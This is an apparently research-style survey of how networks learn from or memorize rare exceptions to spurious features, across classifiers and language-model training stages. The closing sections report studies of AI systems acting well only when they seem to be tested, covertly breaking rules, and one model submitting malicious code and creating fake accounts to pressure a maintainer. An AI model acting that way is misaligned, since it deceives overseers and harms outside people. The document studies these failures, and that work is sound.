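In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several standard image networks and of BERT, an early pretrained language model. They minimized the unweighted average loss until each network fitted nearly all its training examples. Some networks started from pretrained weights and others from random ones.

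The tasks were Waterbirds, two tasks based on CelebA, and MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature in MultiNLI is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which usually accompanies a contradiction.

Pham and colleagues report that larger networks did no worse on the worst group in any setup, though in their conclusion they limit this to "almost all" setups. Size made little difference for networks that started from random weights. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

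Increasing model size was a poor substitute for using group labels, however. On Waterbirds, the paper's model trained without weighting misclassified 60.5% of the worst group, about four times the error rate of the 2019 method that minimizes loss on the worst group.

The flat results from random weights fit the theory of Bombari and Mondelli, in which adding parameters to an already very large model does not increase its reliance on the spurious feature. Another theoretical analysis is more favourable to size. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied regression on two groups whose inputs look alike but whose outputs follow different rules:

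$$y = \beta_{\text{min}}\cdot x + \varepsilon \ \text{ (minority)}, \qquad y = \beta_{\text{maj}}\cdot x + \varepsilon \ \text{ (majority)}.$$

The model computes many fixed random features of the input and learns only how to weight them. If several solutions fit the training data exactly, it uses the one with the smallest norm. Overparameterization generally improved the model's predictions on minority examples or kept them stable.

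This is weaker support than it seems. Maity and colleagues first analysed a plain linear model, in which overparameterization made minority predictions worse when the signal was strong relative to the noise. They judged that model inadequate because it disagreed with experiments on deep networks, so the second model's agreement with them is not independent confirmation. Nothing in an input indicates its group, so their data also contain no cue like the background in Waterbirds.

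### Reconciling the results on size

The experiments differ in what training minimized, which weights the network started from, and which layers training could change.

| Experiment | Objective | Starting weights | Layers trained | Effect of size on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Reweighted | Random | All | Worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Reweighted | Pretrained | Last only | Worse |
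| Pham and colleagues, same Waterbirds setup | Unweighted | Pretrained | Last only | Error falls, then stays near 50% |
| Pham and colleagues, pretrained networks | Unweighted | Pretrained | All | Better or unchanged |
| Pham and colleagues, new networks | Unweighted | Random | All | Unchanged |
| Maity and colleagues, random features | Unweighted | Random | Last only | Better or stable |

The two Waterbirds experiments that trained only the last layer differ mainly in their objective, and only the one that used reweighting gave small models an advantage that larger models could lose.

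Pretraining matters too, because when the whole network was trained, making it larger helped only if it started from pretrained weights. Training more of the network may also help, since the deeper pretrained networks kept improving on Waterbirds while models with only the last layer trained levelled off. But the deeper networks also had better pretrained features, so this comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of training more layers.

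A possible explanation is that "larger" covers two different changes. In the last-layer experiments, a larger model has more random combinations of the same pretrained features, so it has more room to memorize but no new information about birds. A larger pretrained network also has more room to memorize, but it may have learned to recognize birds better as well. In the earlier comparison, extra room makes each exception easier to memorize, which favours the spurious feature, while better pretraining makes the core feature easier to use. The net effect of size depends on which change is greater.

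Pretrained networks can still memorize. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained networks (trained them further on a particular task) while balancing the classes, for example by giving blond and non-blond people equal influence. Balancing classes requires no group labels. Larger networks generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable balancing method.

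When LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by repeating examples from the smaller class or weighting them more heavily, worst-group accuracy collapsed late in training on CelebA and on a dataset of toxic comments. They attribute this to overfitting on the rarest group within the smaller class. CelebA has 5.71 non-blond people for every blond one, so each blond man counted nearly six times as much as before. Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse in worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds, where this removed more than two-thirds of the already scarce landbirds over water.

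### Size without fine-tuning

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Without any fine-tuning, each model assigned an image to the description it matched best. The models therefore had no labelled exceptions from the task to memorize, and the results reflect what they learned in pretraining.

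One test used CelebA. Another used UrbanCars, where the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are both spurious features that can suggest the wrong type of car. The table gives the rank correlations of performance with model size and with the amount of pretraining data, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship.

| | General accuracy (ImageNet) | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
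|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models also tend to differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only size changed. On average, the larger model gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 on the worst group in CelebA and 4.2 on the worst group in UrbanCars. The UrbanCars loss is weak evidence of harm, because the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. In one model family, accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as size increased. Size was a poor predictor of UrbanCars accuracy overall. The correlation between them was 0.05, or 0.19 with a different set of text descriptions.

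Data quality may matter more. Models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the models also differ in architecture.

### Learning a rule from rare exceptions

Experiments on language models show that a network can both fit its exceptions and learn from them. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained models on the 393,000 sentence pairs of MultiNLI (MNLI). They studied a different spurious feature, word overlap. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from it.

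The word-overlap cue fails for a pair such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". MNLI contains 727 clear exceptions of this kind, less than 0.2% of the data. Tu and colleagues measured reliance on word overlap with HANS, a separate test of 30,000 pairs built from templates, on which guessing scores about 50%.

| Model | Size | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
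|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random weights | Base | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT | Base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT | Large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa | Base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa | Large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The large version of BERT has about three times as many parameters as the base version and scored 9 points higher on HANS. Pretraining a base-size model on ten times as much text raised the score by 12 points.

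Pretraining helped the models learn from exceptions, but they still needed the exceptions. Tu and colleagues took the training pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and removed those whose two sentences shared the most words. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

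That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 clear exceptions. The models had evidently also learned from weaker exceptions, in which most but not all of the words overlap. The large RoBERTa model was slightly less affected than the others.

#### Fitting the exceptions without losing the rule

The base BERT model stopped improving on ordinary MNLI pairs after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who stopped training when average accuracy levelled off would have missed much of this improvement.

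Tu and colleagues also tracked MNLI's own exceptions, which they defined as pairs with at least 80% overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. As the loss on the training exceptions fell, accuracy on held-out exceptions rose, levelling off around the tenth pass. The training loss approached zero only after the fifteenth pass, when the network came close to interpolating its exceptions. Accuracy on the held-out exceptions had not fallen by then.

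Tu and colleagues leave open why pretrained models do not overfit to the exceptions. They used an unweighted objective, which may be part of the reason. When LaBonte and colleagues gave a small class more weight, the networks that collapsed included a BERT model.

The models also learned something narrower than the full rule, because exceptions of one kind helped them much less with exceptions of another. About 85% of the 727 exceptions belong to one of the three categories in HANS, the one in which the second sentence merely reuses words from the first. The base BERT model scored 76% on that category but only 59% and 53% on the other two, in which the second sentence copies a continuous phrase or a complete grammatical unit.

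#### Why paraphrases were harder

Pretraining helped little on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The spurious feature is again shared words. Swapping "smart" and "dumb" in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" changes the meaning but not the words. Of the 364,000 training pairs, 247 use exactly the same words but differ in meaning.

A BERT model without pretraining scored 40.6% on PAWS, a test made of such pairs. The pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, and the larger ones did not consistently score higher.

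Tu and colleagues suggest that this kind of exception takes more examples to learn. To check, they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS the models improved slowly and struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences have more complex grammar and are longer, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 for HANS.

Training on related tasks at the same time raised the base BERT model's score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 exceptions from the paraphrase data erased most of this gain, lowering the score to 38.2%. The extra tasks seem to have helped the model learn from the exceptions already in that data.

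### How pretraining changes the number of exceptions needed

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

They then fine-tuned each model on classification tasks with two possible rules. In one task, the label depended on whether the main verb ended in "-ing", but every positive example also contained the word "the" and no negative one did. The researchers replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with exceptions, in which only the verb gave the right answer. They tested the models on new sentence structures, so recognizing the training sentences would not help.

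| Pretraining text | Share of exceptions at which models came to prefer the grammatical rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | No complete shift, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already partway there with no exceptions |

In a training set of 10,000 examples, 0.1% is only 10 sentences. More pretraining reduced the number of exceptions a model needed. Model size could explain some of this reduction, because the researchers also used smaller models with the smaller pretraining sets.

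The models could represent grammatical features long before they preferred them. On control tasks with no competing cue, most models learned to classify sentences by grammar almost perfectly, including many with little pretraining. The same models chose the superficial cue when both were available. Only the model with the most pretraining often favoured grammar when the training data contained no exceptions to the superficial cue, and it still frequently chose the superficial cue.

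The results also varied by cue. Most models ignored sentence length even when it predicted the label perfectly, but they tended strongly to rely on whether a sentence was capitalized like a title. When capitalization competed with a rule about irregular verbs, the public model needed exceptions in 0.1% of the data to learn the rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1%.

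#### Trading availability against evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, offer a way to predict such differences. They measure availability by a feature's minimum description length, or MDL: the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's value for every example, given the model's representations. A feature that a classifier can learn from a few examples has a low MDL. The ratio

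$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{spurious feature})}{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{core feature})}$$

is high when the core feature is relatively easy to pick up.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the core feature was whether it contained a 1, the ratio was slightly above 1, and the network learned the right rule from exceptions in 0.1% of the data. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when exceptions were a large part of the data.

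The same trade-off appeared in language models. Across 20 grammar tasks, Lovering and colleagues measured the smallest share of exceptions each model needed to perform almost perfectly. This share fell as the ratio rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to pick up than the spurious one, models could learn the right rule without any exceptions.

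BERT and T5 could learn every core feature when it had no competition, so an inability to detect these features did not cause their errors. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that availability causes the difference. Testing this would require making a feature more available and checking whether the model then needed fewer exceptions.

More pretraining has not removed spurious reliance from later models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, though it did not test reasoning models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 spurious patterns to test 15 large models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best frequently relied on those patterns.

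### When a larger network fits without learning

Architecture also affects availability. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, on *parity* features. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a subset of about half the bits contains an odd number of 1s. The network has to learn which bits are in the subset. Longer strings make the feature less available, and wrong labels make it less reliable.

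The transformers tended to learn the parity rule despite wrong labels, while the perceptrons more often overfitted to the errors. But the perceptrons were better at learning long parity features, especially with more data. Paren did not match the models in size, learning rate or regularization, and at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters. The differences in performance therefore reflect these particular setups, not architecture alone.

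With an 18-bit feature and no wrong labels, the same transformer design produced very different outcomes:

| Training examples | Training steps | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new strings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% | Memorized |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | Learned almost nothing |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | Learned the rule |

Model size was the same in each case, so no one could have predicted the result from the parameter count. Scaling up can even hurt performance. A transformer with twice the width, 30 times the data and twice the training steps did worse than the original, apparently because the steps had not increased enough for the amount of data.

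In another experiment, which more closely resembles the bird classifiers, Paren combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one perfectly reliable feature. Given 8,000 examples, both perceptrons and transformers fitted about 99.9% of them, but they struggled to use the reliable feature once it was 10 bits long (14 if the unreliable features were only 2 bits each). Training on new examples at every step, which prevented memorization, helped the perceptrons, but the transformers often did worse and sometimes learned almost nothing.

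### Pretrained goals and pretrained proxies

These experiments concern features, so applying their results to goals is an inference. A language model's pretraining text contains many true and false statements and many examples of what people like to hear. The model may therefore already represent both "be correct" and "please the rater" before any rater marks an answer. Learning to pursue either goal would then take much less training than learning it from scratch.

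The number of distinguishing situations needed would depend on how much easier it is to predict the rater's reactions than to represent correctness. Pretraining could narrow this gap by making correctness easier to represent, or widen it by making the rater's reactions even easier to predict. A larger model could also narrow or widen the gap, and it might memorize the exceptions more easily.

A model's knowledge of the intended goal is not evidence that it has that goal. Warstadt and colleagues' models could classify sentences by grammar but still classified them by the word "the". Similarly, a language model that can identify the correct answer when asked might still give the pleasing one when the two differ.

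Developers could adapt the measure of Lovering and colleagues to estimate the gap. They would collect answers that are correct but unwelcome, or pleasing but wrong, and compare how easily a classifier can learn each property from the model's internal representations. If correctness were much harder to learn than pleasingness, they should expect to need more situations that distinguish the two. The link may also hold when training uses rewards instead of labels, since *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias there. Nobody has yet shown that the measure predicts which goal a model will pursue.

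Those situations would also need to vary. The base BERT model learned most about the kind of exception that dominated its training data. Similarly, a model corrected for flattery in medical answers might still flatter people about their business plans. This is another reason to withhold whole families of situations for testing.

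## Checking the post-training of a language model

A language model can memorize exceptions only if it has enough capacity to store them and they appear often enough in training. Both conditions vary between training stages, so a developer has to check each stage separately.

### Room to store exceptions

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can memorize by training small models on random sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Random sequences follow no rule, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits for such estimates.

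That capacity is very small compared with pretraining data. Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its data and training recipe, has a version with 7 billion parameters. If the estimate holds at that size, this version could store about 25 billion bits. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that its developers pretrained it on 5.93 trillion tokens. It could therefore store about one bit per 235 tokens, which is too little to memorize a typical passage. When Morris and colleagues trained models on a large enough set of text without duplicates, the models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones.

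Pretraining therefore resembles the mouse games with new levels in every batch, where agents neglected rare exceptions or learned from them. This comparison does not apply to repeated text, and developers repeat some text on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes giving extra weight to science and mathematics.

The model has more capacity per token of data in post-training than in pretraining. Olmo 3's post-training data come to 45 billion tokens, which gives the model about half a bit of capacity for each token. The amount of information about which behaviour people want is smaller still. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that the developers of the earlier OLMo 2 used 378,000 preference examples. A label that only shows which of two answers is better carries at most one bit, so the labels together carry at most 378,000 bits.

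Even an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model fixed, could memorize the preference labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) estimates that a common size of adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits, some 200 times what those labels contain. Capacity therefore hardly limits the memorizing of preferences, which depends more on how often the model sees each example and how the training objective uses it.

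### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked answers. The recipe for Olmo 3 in *WildTrace* (2026) goes through them twice, as does the recipe for a small OLMo 2 model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026).

After two passes through its training data, the model is still far from fitting it. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on long worked solutions. They kept the number of training updates constant, so runs with more passes used fewer examples.

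| Passes over the data | Training tokens predicted correctly | Accuracy on new reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 78.8% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 100% | 38.8% |

The model did best on new problems after it had completely memorized its training solutions. This fits the earlier finding that memorizing does harm only when it replaces something the model would otherwise have learned. However, the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29.1% after eight training passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

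These experiments had no spurious feature, and some of the improvement had little to do with reasoning. Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after one pass, and 89% after 32. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also helped it about as much as training on correct ones. So developers can't tell from these results whether heavy repetition is safe when a few examples have to correct a proxy. But if they adopt it, supervised fine-tuning will move into the range of repetition where the bird classifiers memorized their exceptions.

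### Reward models and the pairs they memorize

A reward model scores answers in place of a human rater. Developers train it on pairs of answers so that the one people preferred gets the higher score, usually by treating the difference in scores as a measure of confidence:

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked which pairs a reward model learns individually. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 overlapping portions of each of two preference datasets. Each pair was in 20 of the portions and missing from the other five, so they could calculate

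$$\text{memorization} = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out}).$$

This is the comparison between old and new situations recommended for agents, made for every pair. The researchers then looked for properties of the answers that predicted the result, using 84 measured features and information about who wrote and rated the answers.

On unseen pairs, the reward models gave higher scores to longer and more complex answers. When people had preferred the simpler answer, the models' success at matching that choice depended more on having trained on that pair. In the PRISM dataset, the most heavily memorized pairs were those in which people had chosen a brief answer, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the reward models scored compliance higher on unseen pairs and had to memorize the cases where people preferred a refusal.

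The reward models also picked up the styles of particular chatbots. PRISM contains answers from 21 chatbots, and the reward models came to favour the ones people usually liked. They did much worse on unseen pairs in which a less popular chatbot had given the better answer. The evidence about agreeing with the user was weaker, since the three measures of flattery explained little of the overall results.

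This study comes closest to the classifier finding of the language-model studies discussed here, because the models follow a usual cue on new pairs and memorize pairs that contradict it. But the features are only associated with memorizing, and the researchers did not alter them to test their effect. Preferences are also less clear-cut than bird labels. Someone may choose a one-word answer on a whim, and a model would have to memorize that choice whatever rule it had learned. The reward models ranked only 63% of new pairs correctly in PRISM and 69% in the other dataset.

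The models also did not mainly memorize difficult exceptions. The best predictor of success on a training pair was how strongly people preferred one answer, but this was a weak predictor of success on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the models reduced their loss by becoming more confident about pairs they already ranked correctly.

The length of training matters too. The researchers made three passes to study memorization, but accuracy on new pairs was highest after the first, at 65% and 72%. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably have a model that memorized less and left more exceptions unfitted. In a smaller version of the experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters memorized slightly more than the original and did little better on new pairs.

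When developers use a reward model to train a chatbot, the chatbot writes new answers, and the exceptions the reward model memorized don't help it score them. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the chatbot is rewarded for length, so the reward model's spurious reliance becomes reward misspecification for the chatbot. In the rated-answers example, the model learned directly from the marks. A reward model in between would pass on the proxy but few of its exceptions.

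### What reinforcement learning stores

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested how much training data a model memorizes through a reward model. They counted a piece of code as memorized if a model produced a near-copy when given the beginning, and a comparison model that had not trained on it didn't. A model fine-tuned directly on their examples memorized 17.6% of them. When they instead used the examples to train a reward model, and then used the reward model to train the code model, the code model memorized 0.9%.

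Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on preference pairs, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less so. Pappu and colleagues found that models trained with one such method memorized 18% to 20% of the examples. The Olmo recipes also use this kind of training, though with only one pass over the data.

Reinforcement learning often reuses prompts but generates new answers each time. A stage of the small OLMo 2 recipe runs for 2,604 steps, with 48 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. If the stage uses the 29,900 examples reported for OLMo 2, each prompt comes up about four times. Some research runs repeat prompts more often. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), for example, uses ten passes. Pappu and colleagues found that their models had memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts even after 70 passes.

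However, a test for near-copying can miss some memorization, because a model could memorize that it should answer a particular question honestly without being able to recite the question. Tan and colleagues used a broader measure. They calculated, in bits, how much training improved a model's predictions of the correct answers to its training examples, beyond the improvement on unseen examples. They trained the same adapter on 2,000 addition problems, either by imitation or with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Both versions got about 94% of new problems right. The version trained by imitation stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO version stored about 57.

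They then added "secrets", random codes that the model could answer only by memorizing them. With imitation, the model stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones, but with GRPO it stored none. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, the model produced 1,536 answers over three passes, and no more than ten were correct. A model is rarely rewarded for an answer it rarely produces, and an agent that has to find the cheese by chance has the same difficulty.

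GRPO compares the answers it samples for a prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. If all of them earn the same reward, it learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose a question is an exception to "please the rater", and the model gives the unwelcome but correct answer once in a hundred attempts. The chance that 16 attempts include at least one correct answer is

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%,$$

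and over four visits to the question it is about 47%. If the model gives that answer only once in a thousand attempts, the chance over four visits is about 6%. Most such exceptions would never correct the model at all. They would count as distinguishing situations on paper, but the model would neglect them.

A model can retain material it memorized in an earlier stage of training. Pappu and colleagues found that 43% to 47% of the 319 examples one model had memorized during fine-tuning remained memorized after reinforcement learning. A check on the finished model therefore has to include exceptions from every stage.

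| Stage | Typical use of each example | How closely the model fits it | Likeliest result for a rare exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About once, apart from repeated text | Loosely | Neglected, or the rule learned |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Two or three passes | Partly, but fully after about 32 passes | Memorizing more likely with each pass |
| Reward model or direct preference training | One pass, sometimes three | Partly | Some memorizing |
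| Reinforcement learning | Several visits, with new answers each time | No fixed answer to fit | Neglected if the model rarely gives the rewarded answer |

The last column is an inference from these experiments, most of which used small models. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) found little research on memorization during reinforcement learning.

Models can also learn general rules by imitation, not only by reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the two methods comparable data. When supervised fine-tuning had as many correct solutions to learn from as reinforcement learning, it generalized much better than it did with fewer. When they matched the total number of attempts instead, it did as well as reinforcement learning. The larger datasets included more of the less common ways to solve a problem,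 and these taught the models something they could use elsewhere.

### Which features reinforcement learning favours

When language models learn from labels, the number of exceptions needed depends on how available the core feature is. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, by Cruz, Pona and colleagues, was the first test of whether this also holds for reinforcement learning.

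They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews. The model earned reward for a positive continuation if the prompt contained a core feature, and for a negative one if it didn't. Another program judged the tone. In one task, the core feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious feature was the word "A" at the start. In ordinary training prompts, the two appeared together or not at all, as in "A film review" and "Movie review". An exception would begin "A movie review".

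Cruz and colleagues used Lovering and colleagues' availability ratio, which is higher when the core feature is easier to pick up relative to the spurious one. They measured evidence as the share of training prompts that had the spurious feature but not the core one.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Availability ratio | Share of exceptions needed for high reward on new exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
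| A dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| A rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The first and last tasks have the same two features with their roles reversed, so comparing them comes close to varying only availability. A larger version of GPT-2 and a set of tasks about toxic language gave similar results.

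The models did not always learn the whole rule. The training data had no prompts with the core feature but not the spurious one, and for most of the harder tasks, adding exceptions did not reliably help the models on such prompts. The researchers suggest that a model may have learned a separate special case for each of the three kinds of training prompt, which would be broader than memorizing single prompts but narrower than following the core feature.

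Each run used about 51,000 prompts from a set of 24,576, so a typical prompt appeared only twice. The model had little opportunity to memorize, so neglect more likely explains its failures on new exceptions. The researchers did not report success on the old exceptions separately, so their results can't confirm this explanation. They also left out runs that failed on ordinary prompts, and each task had only one spurious feature.

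### Spurious cues in a tenth or nine-tenths of the data

Later work has used larger models, though with different training methods. In May 2025, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues evaluated 162 trained models in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each of nine datasets, using either supervised fine-tuning or one of two methods that learn directly from preferences, DPO and KTO. They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples in each dataset.

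Some patterns were irrelevant cues, such as a date that appeared in every correct answer about a document. Others narrowed the data, such as by limiting every answer in a set of arithmetic problems to between 1 and 5. The table gives accuracy on a broader set of questions, averaged over the three sizes.

| Task and planted pattern | Method | Pattern in 10% | Pattern in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, particular words in correct solutions | Supervised | 55.1% | 56.7% |
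| Arithmetic, particular words in correct solutions | DPO | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | Supervised | 53.8% | 64.3% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | KTO | 80.0% | 75.1% |
| Documents, preferred reply always "no answer" | Supervised | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| Documents, preferred reply always "no answer" | DPO | 30.9% | 28.4% |

Increasing the amount of the spurious pattern sometimes did great harm and sometimes did none. The preference methods did better on arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about documents. Two of the three instruction-following tasks were too hard to be informative for most of the models, whose accuracy was at or near zero.

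Shuieh and colleagues think larger models may be more robust but call the evidence inconclusive. In the "no answer" task, the largest model's score fell the most under supervised fine-tuning, from 47.2% to 7.0%. Under KTO, its score fell the least, from 34.1% to 31.2%, while the middle-sized model's score fell from 29.7% to 6.9%.

The study is weak evidence about very rare exceptions because even in the 90% datasets, one example in ten lacked the pattern. That is 50 times the share of clear exceptions to word overlap that BERT and RoBERTa had to learn from. Most of the examples without the pattern were also not true exceptions. An ordinary pair of answers with no date gives the model no reason to rely on dates, but it doesn't penalize the model for doing so, as a wrong answer with a date would.

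The researchers also measured task accuracy, not how often a model followed the cue. They didn't compare old and new exceptions, so we can't tell from the results whether a model neglected the exceptions or memorized them. The worst result may not involve a spurious feature, since a model that mostly sees "no answer" rewarded learns from its data to give that response.

### When training contains no exceptions

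If the examples contain no exceptions, more capacity or more passes cannot make a model memorize exceptions as classifiers do. The clearest such case in a language model is in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where Gopher asked a needless question after ten worked examples with two unknowns each. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and the researchers did not retrain it.

Shah and colleagues report that Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, so it had not learned to always ask two questions. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, even though it was instructed to give the value once all the variables were known.

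A worked example with no unknowns would have been a distinguishing situation. A developer could have written one for Gopher in a minute, but only after noticing that the other ten examples all contained unknowns.

In larger systems, it may be unclear whether the training data contained an exception. *Goal Misgeneralization* also lists InstructGPT, which gave informative answers to harmful requests although its developers wanted it to be harmless as well as helpful. The developers had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, so some raters might have rated such answers highly. If raters would have preferred a polite refusal, the model learned the wrong goal, but if they would have rated the refusal lower, the reward was wrong. To tell which happened, a developer has to keep the ratings and find out how raters would have judged a refusal.

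### Recognizing a test as a spurious feature

Developers reward good conduct in situations they can observe and grade, and many of those situations look like tests. A model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test could therefore earn nearly as much reward as one that always behaves well. The exceptions would be graded situations that look like ordinary use, where the first model could lose reward, but it might meet few convincing ones.

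OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The models learned to reason about written principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

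The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that recognizing this made covert actions rarer and that failing to recognize it made them more common. They could not rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement.

So the cue affects the models' behaviour, but the study did not show how they came to rely on it. The researchers did not vary the share of training situations that looked like ordinary use, or compare the models' success on those situations with their success on new ones of the same kind. A model that had neglected such situations and one that had memorized them could have produced the same results.

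*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines a different kind of failure. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. When investigators replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked because it took the target to be part of a simulation, in which case recognizing a test would have made its conduct worse.

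The model often judged that such an attack would be harmful when asked separately, so here too, giving the right answer did not ensure that it acted accordingly.

Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. They might have learned to behave better, to recognize this sort of scenario, or both, and successive models differ in many ways. The investigation measured how often the models attacked in replays of one scenario. It had no situations from their training to compare with new ones, so it can't show whether any of them had memorized exceptions.

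Adding good examples may not prevent this kind of conditional behaviour. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that clean, contrasting data can make an unwanted behaviour conditional in small models.

A developer who controls the training data could separate the possibilities by recording the graded situations that looked like ordinary use and keeping others out of training.

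| What the model learned | Ordinary-looking situations from training | New ordinary-looking situations | New situations that look like tests |
|---|---|---|---|
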